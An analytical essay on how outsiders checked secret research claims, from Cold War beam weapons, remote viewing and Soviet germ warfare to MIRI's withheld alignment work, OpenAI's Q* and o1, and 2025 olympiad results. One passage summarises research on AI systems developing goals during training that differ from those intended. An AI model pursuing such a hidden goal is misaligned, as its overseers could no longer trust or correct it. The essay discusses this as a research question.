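The American Physical Society, the main professional body for physicists in the United States, had meanwhile organised a broader study of beam weapons. It turned down the government's offer to help find federal money and paid for the study with its own funds and grants from two foundations. The panel had access to classified information. *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, presented the panel's findings in April 1987. It estimated that every existing candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality, and that even in the best circumstances it would take a decade or more of intensive research before anyone could judge whether such weapons could work.

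The panel had much less to say about the X-ray laser. The panel's original proposal had excluded any evaluation of power from nuclear explosions as "an inherently classified subject". A subcommittee did review progress on the laser, and the panel concluded that the device existed but that nobody had proved it could be militarily useful. The wording closely follows a remark Miller made to the journal *Science* in 1985, which the panel cited. The panel was therefore endorsing Livermore's own cautious public position, which was still much more accurate than Teller's letters.

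The study took seven months to clear classification review. According to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, the panel submitted a draft it considered unclassified in September 1986, and in December the missile-defence office replied that about half of it was classified. The physicists went through the draft with officials paragraph by paragraph, often substituting their own calculations or references to published work. In March they rejected a censored version and negotiated to restore some of the cuts.

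This process also introduced a mistake. Physics Today (1987) reported that an early draft gave the correct power for chemical lasers, another candidate weapon, but that the missile-defence office changed it. After *Aviation Week* printed the real figure, officials allowed the panel to say that these lasers had exceeded 1 megawatt. The panel corrected the chapter but forgot its first conclusion, which still said 200 kilowatts. Readers of that conclusion would have thought the lasers needed to be 100 times more powerful, when the real factor was 20.

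Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos spotted the inconsistency and listed it with other objections in a 60-page critique. Wood drew on it to attack the study at a briefing for Republican members of Congress, where he also accused some of the physicists of political bias. Canavan disagreed about the bias. "The fault is not in the panel's politics but in its math," he told the magazine.

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987) was more favourable about the technical work. It called the body of the study valuable and said it had raised basically no new issues, but objected that the panel had given no analysis to support its estimate of ten years or more. The objection had some merit, but the estimate has held up well. The panel had also judged that no missile-defence system would include a substantial beam weapon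 before 2000, and none did.

### Remote viewing

Remote viewing is the supposed ability to describe a distant place or a hidden object by psychic means. The CIA began funding research on it in 1972 at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, partly because it worried that the Soviet Union was doing similar work. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Army later took over, and a small unit of viewers at Fort Meade in Maryland tried to answer intelligence agencies' questions about hostages and foreign weapons. The programme, by then called Star Gate, ended in 1995 after costing about $20 million.

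The viewers had some striking successes. In 1974 Pat Price drew a giant crane at a Soviet site that American analysts suspected of beam-weapon research, and satellite photographs showed a similar one. But he also described many things that weren't there.

In 1995, after Congress asked the CIA to consider taking the programme back, the agency hired the American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit, to evaluate it. The institute recruited two experts who were likely to disagree. Jessica Utts, a statistician at the University of California, Davis, had worked with the programme's researchers. Ray Hyman, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, was a long-standing critic of research on psychic powers.

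In a typical laboratory trial, a viewer tried to describe a randomly chosen picture that he or she could not see. A judge then compared the description with five pictures, one of which was the target, and ranked them from 1 for the best match to 5 for the worst. If the viewer had no information about the target, its average rank over many trials should be 3. Utts measured success with this formula:

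effect size = (3 − average rank) / √2

In her 1995 assessment for the evaluation, Utts reported an effect size of about 0.2 for SRI's remote viewing experiments. The effect size is the difference between the target's average rank and the 3 expected by chance, divided by √2, the standard deviation of a rank chosen at random from 1 to 5. An effect size of 0.2 therefore means an average rank of about 2.7. That is a small effect, but over about 1,000 trials it puts the result about 6.3 standard errors above chance (0.2 × √1,000). Luck alone would produce a result at least that high less than once in a billion times. Utts also pointed to similar results from other laboratories. She concluded that researchers had established psychic functioning by the standards of any other science.

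Hyman accepted that chance probably couldn't explain the results, but he didn't accept that psychic powers were the only alternative. Over many trials, a small flaw in the method can produce results as statistically significant as a small psychic ability would. He noted that the project's director, Edwin May, was the only judge who ranked the pictures in nearly all the later remote viewing experiments. Secrecy had also kept other scientists from looking for flaws in these experiments or repeating them.

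Outsiders had already found a flaw in some of SRI's early work, which its researchers had published openly. The psychologists David Marks and Richard Kammann reported in *Nature* in 1978 that the transcripts contained clues, such as references to the previous day's target. A judge who had the targets in order could use these clues to match descriptions to places. Defenders of the experiments removed the clues, had a new judge repeat the matching and still reported success. The flaw was an ordinary mistake, and critics could find it only because they had access to the material.

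Hyman's argument is stronger than Utts's. Utts showed that the scores were too high to be luck, but her calculation can't show whether they came from psychic ability, leaked information or a biased judge. Sceptical laboratories have not been able to reproduce the effect reliably in the decades since. The claim that remote viewing exists is formally unresolved but very probably false.

The evaluators were firmer about remote viewing's value to spies, finding no case in which information from it had guided an intelligence operation. The viewers' descriptions were usually vague and needed a lot of interpretation. In some of the famous successes, the viewers may have known more about the target beforehand than the published stories suggested.

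May correctly complained that the evaluators had looked at only a small part of the programme, mainly its last few years. A longer review might have turned up better cases, but the programme's managers were fighting to keep it open, so they had every reason to present their best ones. The claim that remote viewing was useful for intelligence is refuted, at least for the work the evaluators saw.

### What the reviewers caught and what they missed

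The most useful check on the X-ray laser came from physicists at Los Alamos, a rival weapons laboratory. They had clearance and technical knowledge, and they could put their own instruments next to a nuclear explosion. GAO's staff had clearance but could only read documents and ask questions. GAO might have learned more by asking Los Alamos to estimate the laser's brightness from the raw data than it did by asking Livermore's scientists whether they agreed with Teller.

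The American Physical Society's reviewers acknowledged a similar limit. George Pake, who chaired the committee that checked the study, wrote that the panel had not evaluated how well the research programme was being run. Physics Today printed his explanation that the secrecy and range of the work made such an evaluation unrealistic. But he also assured outsiders that no hidden information would overturn the study's basic conclusions. An uncleared physicist could not have given this assurance, which applied only to the study's own cautious conclusions and did not support claims that the panel had not examined.

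Remote viewing was easier to judge than the X-ray laser in one respect, because evaluators could ask intelligence officers whether they had ever used the information, while the laser weapon didn't exist yet. Officials deciding whether to pay for the laser needed to know how uncertain its measurements were, and the people best placed to tell them worked for Batzel.

George Dacey, a former president of Sandia National Laboratories, carried out the Energy Department's other inquiry. He concluded that Batzel had acted within his authority when he asked Woodruff not to put his objections in writing. Dacey added only that the record would have been more complete if Woodruff had documented his views more fully.

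## Soviet secret programmes as described abroad and as found on inspection

The auditors and physicists who reviewed the X-ray laser could question the people building it. American intelligence officers studying Soviet weapons research mostly had satellite photographs, and had to guess what was happening inside the buildings. They were describing programmes that they themselves attributed to the Soviets, so any errors were theirs rather than those of the people who held the secret. Such errors show what people tend to imagine when they know a secret exists but can't see it.

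### The beam weapon at Semipalatinsk

Major General George Keegan ran US Air Force intelligence until January 1977. From 1973 he had monitored Soviet work at a site about 35 miles south of Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. He became convinced that the site was for a charged-particle beam weapon, which would use an accelerator to fire electrons or protons at incoming warheads. He spent two years trying to persuade other agencies, then retired and made his case publicly. That May *Aviation Week* (1977) warned that a Soviet breakthrough might soon produce a weapon "capable of neutralizing the entire United States ballistic missile force".

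American visitors toured the site in September 1992 and found a test station for nuclear rockets. A nuclear rocket engine pumps liquid hydrogen through a hot reactor, which turns it into gas that expands out through a nozzle. *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) compares the published evidence for a beam weapon with what the visitors found.

| What the Americans saw | How Keegan and his supporters read it | What it was |
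|---|---|---|
| A building 700 feet long with concrete walls 10 feet thick | A hall for the accelerator and its power sources | A test hall for three reactors |
| Steel spheres about 18 metres across, set in granite | Stores for energy from nuclear explosions or pulsed generators | Liquid hydrogen tanks |
| Tank cars full of liquid hydrogen | Supplies for the pumps on the beam's tubes | Rocket propellant |
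| Five rings of sensors, about 5 kilometres apart | Instruments for tracking the beam or measuring its impact | Radiation monitors |
| Large hydrogen flames with traces of tritium | Energy released in tests of the beam | Propellant burning during reactor tests |

American analysts first thought that the sensors followed drifting clouds of hydrogen, which was close to the truth, but the layout was so precise that some of them came to favour the beam explanation.

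Other officials rejected Keegan's conclusion at the time. President Carter said he saw no likelihood of a Soviet breakthrough in a new weapon that would endanger the United States. Defense Secretary Harold Brown called the claim "without foundation", and the CIA didn't believe it either. Daniel Graham, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, thought Keegan had combined too many worst-case assumptions. He said any one of them might prove true, but a conclusion that depended on all of them never would.

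Graham was right about the result, but his reasoning was a little too simple. Keegan needed five guesses to be right. If they had been unrelated, each with an even chance, all five would have been right only one time in 32. But they were related, because if the building did contain an accelerator, the spheres and the hydrogen probably served it too. The bigger problem was that a rocket test station explained all five observations equally well, so together they gave no reason to favour an accelerator. Pike found no sign that anyone had suggested a test station.

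Foreign observers missed the Soviet nuclear rocket partly because the United States had ended its own nuclear rocket programme before the Soviet tests began, the Soviet government had not announced one, and nobody could see what such a rocket would be for. Soviet engineers also ran their tests when American photographic satellites weren't overhead.

American intelligence reportedly saw more than half a dozen tests around 1976, which doesn't fit the dates the Soviet side later gave. Soviet physicists also seem to have used a reactor at Semipalatinsk for some laser experiments. None of this is evidence of a particle beam weapon, so Keegan's claim is refuted. Even some young Russian scientists had believed the claim, and arrived at Semipalatinsk in the 1980s hoping to work on "Keegan's beam". They were disappointed to learn that it didn't exist.

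Despite the official denials, the Carter administration began funding work on a large chemical laser in 1978, an aiming system in 1979 and a programme for big mirrors in 1980. Pike says the furore over Keegan's charges gave this expansion its political impetus, though he doesn't show that the projects would have failed without it. They later became the basis of the Strategic Defense Initiative.

### The lasers at Sary Shagan

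In April 1985 the Pentagon made a similar claim about Sary Shagan, a missile-defence test range beside Lake Balkhash in Kazakhstan. It wrote in its booklet *Soviet Military Power* that the Soviet Union had "two ground-based lasers that are capable of attacking satellites in various orbits" (quoted in Hoffman, 2010, *The Glasnost tours*). An artist's drawing showed a domed building firing a white beam into the sky.

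On 8 July 1989 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov took ten Americans to see that building. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which favoured arms control, had organised the group. It included three members of Congress, two reporters and the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel. They had only about three hours there, and no laser specialist with them, because the Soviet side confirmed the visit so late. But they took more than 100 photographs, and American intelligence experts agreed that it was the building in the drawing.

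In an account printed with Velikhov's *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* (1989), von Hippel writes that the group expected something like the 2-megawatt laser at White Sands in New Mexico. Instead they found 19 small ruby lasers with a combined average output of about 100 watts, and a carbon dioxide laser. The carbon dioxide laser had a stated power of 20 kilowatts, but only 1 or 2 kilowatts reached the device that pointed the beam at the sky.

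It is easy to check whether such a beam could hurt a satellite. Even a perfect beam spreads as it travels:

spot width ≈ 2.44 × wavelength × distance / width of the beam at the start

The carbon dioxide laser had a wavelength of 10.6 micrometres, and its beam was at most 30 centimetres wide when it left the building. At 400 kilometres the beam would therefore have spread to about 35 metres across. If all 20 kilowatts had reached that distance, each square metre would have received about 21 watts, compared with about 1,360 watts from sunlight in space.

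The visitors estimated that the laser would have to be 1,000 times more powerful to damage a satellite. That would have made the beam about 16 times as strong as sunlight, so the estimate doesn't look exaggerated. Thomas Cochran, one of the organisers, also said the laser was about 1,000 times weaker than the American one in New Mexico. This comparison was less fair, because the Soviet laser produced 20 kilowatts and the American one 2 megawatts, which is 100 times as much. His figure is right only if one subtracts the losses inside the Soviet building but not any in the American one.

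The rest of the equipment wasn't suitable for a weapon either. Cochran, Paine and von Hippel (1989), in *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym*, reported that the mirrors had no cooling and stood open to the outside air. With a very powerful beam, a speck of dust on such a mirror would have burned through its coating. The engineers said they used the lasers to track aircraft. They had tried, most recently in August 1988, to follow a satellite fitted with a special reflector, but couldn't keep the beam on it.

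The visitors saw a huge empty underground room about a kilometre away. Their hosts said that it was built around 1970 for a high-powered laser, and that the project had ended at an early stage. So American analysts were right that the Soviet Union had been interested in laser weapons, but they seem to have mistaken a project that had failed years earlier for one that was succeeding.

The Pentagon didn't change its view. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says*, Pentagon analysts watched the visitors' videotape, and a spokesman said it "just confirms what we have been saying for four years now". A weak laser can sometimes blind a satellite's optics, but the operators would first have had to keep the beam on the satellite. At the time, the Pentagon was requesting $94.5 million for similar American weapons and citing the Soviet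 threat as a reason.

Intelligence experts had apparently doubted the threat in 1985. Representative John Spratt, who went on the visit, said they had seen no sufficiently large source of power but had shared their doubts only in classified briefings, according to a *New York Times* report reposted in The Living Moon's *Russian Military Outposts*. The visitors' figures support those experts. The whole complex had a 5-megawatt supply, and the carbon dioxide laser turned about 5 per cent of the energy it used into light. Even if the laser had used all the electricity, its average output would have been only about 250 kilowatts.

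### Could the Soviets have moved the real laser?

Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon adviser, said in 1989 that the visitors had been duped. In a letter to Physics Today, *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race*, James Benford argued that the Soviets had plenty of time to remove anything they didn't want the Americans to see, because Velikhov had first proposed a visit two years earlier (Benford, 2014).

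Secret Soviet papers about that first proposal test this idea fairly well. *Reference note* (Velikhov, 1987) told party officials that the equipment was exactly what the Soviet Union had publicly said it was, a satellite-tracking system thousands of times too weak to destroy anything. *About the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov* (CPSU Central Committee, 1987), written by the officials who persuaded the leadership to refuse the visit, listed the lasers on the range.

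| Laser | Who gave the figure | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide laser in the building the Americans visited | Soviet engineers, 1989 | 20 kilowatts |
| Terra-3K, for testing how to aim anti-satellite weapons | Soviet officials, 1987 | Up to 5 kilowatts |
| Omega-2M, for air defence | Soviet officials, 1987 | About 700 kilowatts |

The list also included an array of low-power ruby lasers. The officials wrote it for their own leaders more than two years before the visit, and had no obvious reason to understate what they had. Terra-3K and the ruby lasers roughly match what the Americans saw, although the list mentions 49 ruby beams and the visitors counted 19 lasers. The carbon dioxide laser was, if anything, stronger by 1989. So probably no one had removed a powerful laser from that building.

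But the visitors didn't report anything like Omega-2M, which was about 35 times as powerful as the strongest laser they saw. Omega-2M was probably elsewhere on the range. CIA analysts later told the group that there might be a "facility B" where laser research was going on. Benford was therefore right that the visit could have missed something important, though nobody would have had to move it.

The Pentagon's claim was wrong about the building in the drawing. It remains unclear whether Omega-2M could have harmed a satellite. A staff note in the same files, the National Security Archive's *On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*, describes Omega-2M as a laser weapon with no connection to space or missile defence.

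The Soviet denials weren't fully honest either. According to the same note, any specialist could see that Terra-3K was a simulator for aiming weapons, not a measuring device. Velikhov wrote in his 1989 article that the government had stopped its beam-weapon programme around 1972. But Podvig (2013), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, used Soviet archives and other Russian sources to show that a laser programme for missile defence lasted until 1978 and ended because the lasers weren't good enough to intercept warheads.

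The staff who opposed the visit predicted that Americans would accuse the Russians of showing "old stuff" and hiding their real achievements, and Gaffney did roughly that. They also asked why the Soviet Union should have to prove that it *lacked* a weapon. A military that is behind its rival may prefer to be overestimated, so outsiders can't infer either strength or weakness from its silence.

### What Polyus carried

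Benford also argued that the weak lasers at Sary Shagan were misleading because the Soviet Union had launched Polyus, a 1-megawatt carbon dioxide laser, in May 1987. He said the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had watched the launch.

Soviet engineers did have a laser of about that power and had tested it on a transport aircraft, but it wasn't on the spacecraft. Smithsonian magazine's *Soviet Star Wars* reports that they didn't plan to launch it until 1988, on a later craft in the series. The 80-tonne Polyus began as a mock-up for the first flight of a new rocket. By launch it had a radar, a low-power laser for aiming and a set of targets to release and track. It also had equipment for testing how to vent a big laser's exhaust gas without pushing the spacecraft off course. The engineers planned to use xenon and krypton for this test, because carbon dioxide might have revealed to American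 analysts what the spacecraft was for.

Podvig found that officials cancelled the experiments with the targets and the exhaust in February 1987, probably because Gorbachev was trying to negotiate limits on weapons in space. The spacecraft never reached orbit. It fell into the Pacific because a software error left it pointing the wrong way when it fired its engines.

Gruntman (2015), in *Laser space battle station Polyus*, reports that the rocket's chief designer urged Gorbachev to attend the Polyus launch, but Gorbachev did not go. Gruntman reports this even though he had no motive to play Polyus down, since he thinks Western writers have neglected it for political reasons.

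Benford's description of Polyus is overstated, but the programme behind it was real. It began in 1976, seven years before President Reagan announced his own missile-defence plan, and Soviet officials kept it secret while they campaigned against weapons in space.

### Soviet guesses about American weapons

Soviet analysts made the same kind of mistake about the United States that Keegan's supporters had made about a site whose purpose they couldn't recognise. The Soviet analysts couldn't see how the space shuttle made economic sense, so they decided it must have a hidden military purpose, perhaps carrying weapons into orbit or bombing Moscow.

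Westwick (2008) argues in *The strategic offense initiative?* that Soviet leaders also feared the Strategic Defense Initiative as a means of attack, since a laser in orbit might strike targets on the ground with almost no warning. American physicists who examined the idea in 1986 thought it was technically possible but much less effective than the nuclear missiles both sides already had. Reagan assured Gorbachev that attack wasn't the purpose, but Gorbachev had already written to him that neither side could rely on assurances of good intentions.

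A Soviet commission under Velikhov was more sceptical of the technology, concluding that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The American Physical Society's panel reached a similar conclusion in 1987. The Soviet defence industry still won approval in July 1985 for two large programmes of missile defence and space weapons, which included many older projects under a new heading. In both countries, weapons builders could get more money when their government feared the other side's weapons.

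### The biological weapons programme

Some American accusations were correct. In the 1980s US officials said that a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Hoffman found a private admission of this in a Soviet memo from December 1986, and the Soviet foreign minister admitted it publicly in 1989. The CIA had also worked out that the Soviets put the radar in a forbidden place because it was cheaper to build near existing transport.

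Outsiders made their largest error in the other direction, about germ weapons. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning them in 1972. In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies believed the victims had inhaled spores accidentally released from a military laboratory. Anthrax can infect people through food or air, so the deaths alone didn't settle the question, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible.

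In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's chief Communist official in 1979, said that the KGB had admitted military work was the cause. Yeltsin opposed the old regime, but he had little to gain from inventing an accident in his own region. By then Meselson was investigating in the city with Russian and American colleagues. They determined where the victims had lived and worked at the time.

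Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which ran parallel to the north wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever families ate it, and there would be no reason for their homes to line up with the wind. A line of deaths downwind of a germ laboratory is very hard to explain without a leak. This confirmed the American account of the outbreak, and Meselson had changed his mind. Keegan never had evidence like this, because he would have seen hydrogen at Semipalatinsk whether the site was for beams or rockets.

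The leak showed that the army was working with anthrax, but not how large the programme was. The first good evidence of its size came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. The Spectator (1993) reported that his institute belonged to a network that a Soviet general had set up in 1973 to continue germ-weapons research in defiance of the treaty. Pasechnik said that nobody had told him directly why his institute existed, and that he learned about the treaty violation only after he defected. He had some reason to claim ignorance, but if he was telling the truth, analysts relying on satellite images had little chance of discovering the institute's purpose.

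The network was called Biopreparat and was officially a state pharmaceutical agency. Ken Alibek, its deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, writes in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that it had more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan and that the programme was more successful than the Kremlin had dared to hope. Other evidence broadly supports his account of the programme's size, but his claim of success deserves more caution because he was judging his own work. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal papers in which Soviet leaders debated how to maintain the cover-up after Britain and the United States protested. Hoffman writes that one factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, was ready to make tons of anthrax if Moscow gave the order.

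Satellites were much less useful for identifying germ-weapons factories than they were at Semipalatinsk. A germ-weapons factory needs much the same tanks and laboratories as a vaccine factory, so there was always an innocent explanation, and many outsiders accepted it, whereas nobody had thought of the innocent explanation for Semipalatinsk. Americans may also have judged the Soviet Union too much by their own government, which had given up both nuclear rockets and germ weapons by the mid-1970s. That perhaps made it harder to believe that a rival was spending heavily on either.

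A short visit would probably not have corrected the mistake about germ weapons. Visitors to Sary Shagan could inspect the mirrors and ask how much electricity the building used, but visitors to a Biopreparat plant would have seen ordinary pharmaceutical equipment, which their hosts could have said was for vaccines. The Soviet government's denial that it had a laser weapon at Sary Shagan was mostly true, while its denial that it had germ weapons was false. An outsider with only the denials to go on couldn't have told which one to believe.

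## AI research that was withheld and later reported on or released

Defectors, inspectors and archives eventually showed which Soviet denials were true. Outsiders rarely get that kind of access to private AI groups, so most of what we know about their hidden research comes from the groups themselves. Some later reported how the work went, released a product or published a proof that others could check.

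### MIRI's new directions

MIRI started a new set of research projects in 2017 and withheld nearly all the details. Nate Soares announced the secrecy policy in a 2018 post, where he described what the projects were for but wrote that MIRI would not share the technical work "anytime soon".

MIRI's most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to *gradient descent*, the method used to train almost all modern AI. Gradient descent starts with a network full of random numbers and repeatedly adjusts each one to reduce the error in the network's answers. The resulting network works well, but nobody designed it, and even its makers struggle to tell what it is doing. MIRI wanted a method that was just as widely useful but produced systems people could understand from the start. It also planned to build software for experimenting with alignment problems that researchers had previously studied only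 on paper.

Soares called this "blue sky" research and didn't promise a working product. He wanted *deconfusion*, by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. As an example, he said that at ten he had wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, and that by 20 he had learned the concepts that clear up the confusion.

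Progress of this kind is very hard to check, because someone who feels less confused may understand the problem better or may just have got used to it. A physicist can, at least in principle, measure the brightness of an X-ray laser, but Soares conceded that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

He wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research "to die soon", a prediction that held for about two years. He also predicted that secrecy would speed up the work considerably overall, but nobody can test this because no comparable group did the same research openly.

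### From steady progress to failure

| Date | What MIRI reported about the new directions | What it was asking for |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Nobody there expected the work "to die soon" | Job applications from engineers |
| 2019, in its review of 2018 | Progress was "steady and significant", but much slower than it would have liked | More staff |
| December 2019 | Progress was steady but slower than expected, and exciting results should come "reasonably soon" | $1 million in donations |
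| December 2020 | The main project had "largely failed" | Nothing specific |

The December 2019 report was fairly candid for a fundraising appeal. MIRI (2019) asked for $1 million in it, but Soares also told donors that he had expected more exciting results by then and was disappointed. By "steady progress" he meant that he felt less confused each week. For example, he would sometimes notice that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated.

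A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's statement that the project had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether they had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the research.

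Outsiders have only MIRI's word for the bad news about its new research directions, but it is easy to believe. MIRI spent about $17 million on all its work from 2018 to 2020, and the new directions were its largest focus, so the statement must have disappointed donors. MIRI's own policy allowed it to say nothing, yet the person who had raised hopes for the research published the bad news himself. At Livermore, by contrast, Batzel had stopped Woodruff from sending written corrections to Teller's claims about the X-ray laser.

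The earlier reports could be true even though the project failed, because a team can get less confused every week and still be nowhere near a solution. But Soares's forecast of exciting results was wrong, and his sense of steady progress was a poor guide to whether the project would work. MIRI had announced far more directions and hopes than results, so there was little to confirm or refute.

Outsiders can't learn much from the failure because MIRI's online publication list has no paper about the project. Other researchers can't judge which of Soares's three explanations is right, and someone could spend years repeating the same mistake. MIRI had a reason to keep the details private, since Soares still had some hope for the underlying theory, but that reason would disappear if the theory was wrong.

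The same list has 12 articles under 2016, seven under 2017, two under 2018 and three under 2019. The decline began before MIRI announced its policy. The list leaves out many posts on research forums, so it is only a rough measure of how much MIRI published, and it can't be used to measure how much MIRI discovered.

Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's older and more mathematical research, predicted how much progress MIRI would make in five areas during 2018. He then scored its published work on the same scale, where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress.

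| Area | Predicted | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| How an agent should make decisions | 3 | 2 |
| How an agent can model a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
| How to hand a task to a more capable agent | 2 | 1 |
| How to keep an agent's parts from working against it | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The published work fell short of the forecast in three areas and exceeded it in none. In its review of the year, MIRI said that more of its research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected, and warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress. That explanation may well be true, but any secretive group can attribute a shortage of public results to hidden ones. MIRI then stopped making these predictions because it was too hard to guess what it would disclose, so outsiders lost one of the few numerical checks they had.

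### Two papers that MIRI said were coming

In its year-end fundraising appeal, MIRI (2018) called several of its recent public results relatively small compared with two forthcoming papers. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues were writing "The Inner Alignment Problem". Soares was writing the other, about *tiling agents*, which presumably presented the solution he had mentioned in his post that year. We can check whether each paper came out.

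Hubinger's paper, "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems", came out in 2019 and concerns AI systems that develop their own goals during training. Soares had used evolution to explain the worry. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it produced people who want ice cream and video games. Developers might likewise train an AI for one goal and get a system that pursues another, which happened to coincide with good performance in training. The paper covered the subject MIRI had described, and other researchers could read and criticise it.

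An agent "tiles" if it can build a successor like itself, which builds another, and so on, like tiles covering a floor. The difficulty is making sure that each new agent keeps the original goals. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, using a set of axioms called T. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't examine every future action in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. For every statement P, it needs to prove:

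if T proves P, then P is true

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes it hard for an AI to trust a successor that uses the same axioms, T. The AI would need to prove the sentence "if T proves P, then P is true" for every statement P. By the theorem, T can prove that sentence for a particular P only if it can already prove P itself. An AI that could prove the sentence for every P could therefore prove anything, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. It can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

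Soares had announced a solution to the original version of this problem. In its review of 2018, MIRI still described his paper as forthcoming and distinguished it from another tiling result, by Sam Eisenstat, that it had already released. In June 2026, the latest paper by Soares on the subject in MIRI's list of publications was one he had written with Benya Fallenstein in 2015, three years before he announced his solution. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page, which collects posts on the subject from a forum MIRI's researchers often use, had nothing by him after January 2015. Both lists may be incomplete, but he almost certainly never published the paper.

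Soares's claim that he solved the tiling problem is unresolved. He may have found a mistake, decided that the result was dangerous, or lost interest. He may also never have written it up, since he had warned readers that he wasn't putting much time into papers. Other people were still posting about tiling in 2025, which doesn't count against his claim because it covered only the original version of the problem.

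One of the two papers appeared, but two papers are far too few to calculate a success rate. Authorship may have made a difference. Three of Hubinger's four co-authors came from outside MIRI or, like Hubinger himself, had no permanent post there when the work began, so they had their own reasons to want a published paper. Soares was running MIRI, which had just told its staff not to worry about publishing. His claim was also mathematical, so specialists could have checked it without visiting MIRI or running its software.

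### Why MIRI doesn't list its results

MIRI seems to keep quiet only partly because it fears helping others build powerful AI. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, wrote in comments on a discussion forum that people may overestimate the role of this fear. He agreed that it was why MIRI had adopted its policy years earlier. But he said the main reason MIRI doesn't publish complete lists of its outputs and spending is that it wants the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without having to justify every one.

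Sabien accepted that this approach wouldn't suit everyone and wrote that donors who want to pay for a specific, known product should give MIRI less. Secrecy had already made it difficult for some donors to give, according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020).

According to Sabien, a project missing from MIRI's lists could just as easily be a harmless one that hadn't worked as one too dangerous to mention. His explanation is reasonable for an organisation that makes risky bets, but it weakens one argument in MIRI's favour, since someone who knew only the 2018 policy might have assumed that MIRI left a project out because of the danger.

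He also assessed some of the work, stressing that he wasn't speaking for MIRI as a whole. He thought the older mathematical research had been a clear success, and that a large "research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. This was another insider's report of failure, though the dates don't quite match the project that began in 2017, so he may have meant its final stage or something that followed it.

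Sabien added that when MIRI's staff estimate a project's chance of success, they seem to be "pretty calibrated". If so, about one in five of the projects they give a 20 per cent chance should work. Outsiders would need the list of estimates and outcomes to check this, so it is another result that was announced but withheld. MIRI could publish that list without describing the projects, and donors would find it much more useful than a general assurance.

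### OpenAI's Q* and o1

Companies have a commercial reason to release their hidden work eventually, which sometimes lets outsiders check old rumours. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), which relied on two unnamed sources, reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity.

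According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI acknowledged a project called Q* in an internal email after Reuters contacted the company. Some employees thought the project might be a breakthrough towards AI that could match people at unfamiliar tasks. The only achievement Fortune mentioned was that the system reportedly did very well on basic mathematics tests.

Less than ten months later, OpenAI introduced o1. The company had trained the model to work through a long chain of reasoning before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 scored among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad and did better than 89 per cent of competitors on programming problems. Customers could use the new models, so they didn't have to rely on OpenAI's figures.

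Neither news story explained how Q* worked, so its connection to o1 is only a plausible guess. But with o1, OpenAI did build a model that was good at mathematical reasoning soon after the rumours began. If Q* was an early version of o1, its reported test results were, if anything, modest compared with o1's.

The reported ability was probably real, but the researchers' warning about humanity remains unresolved. They may have been worried about where the method would lead, not about the system they had at the time, and a model's good exam results don't show whether that worry was justified. Reporters who treated the ability and the warning as a single "breakthrough" made it hard for readers to see how different the evidence for each was.

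Even a released model may be available for only a few years. OpenAI has withdrawn the first two versions of o1 from its API and plans to retire o1 itself, so outsiders are losing the chance to repeat the original tests.

### The 2025 mathematics olympiad

In July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. That score was enough for a gold medal. OpenAI didn't plan to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months, but it published the model's answers straight away.

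The answers were full written proofs, so any competent mathematician could check them for errors. Three former medallists had graded them for OpenAI. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for its own model, whose answers the contest's official markers had graded.

Wei also said that OpenAI's model had worked under the same time limits as the students, without the internet or other tools. Nobody could check this by reading the proofs, which would have looked the same if researchers had run the model a hundred times and kept the best attempt. There is no evidence that they did, and Google's result made OpenAI's more believable, but the company's statements are still the only source for the test conditions.

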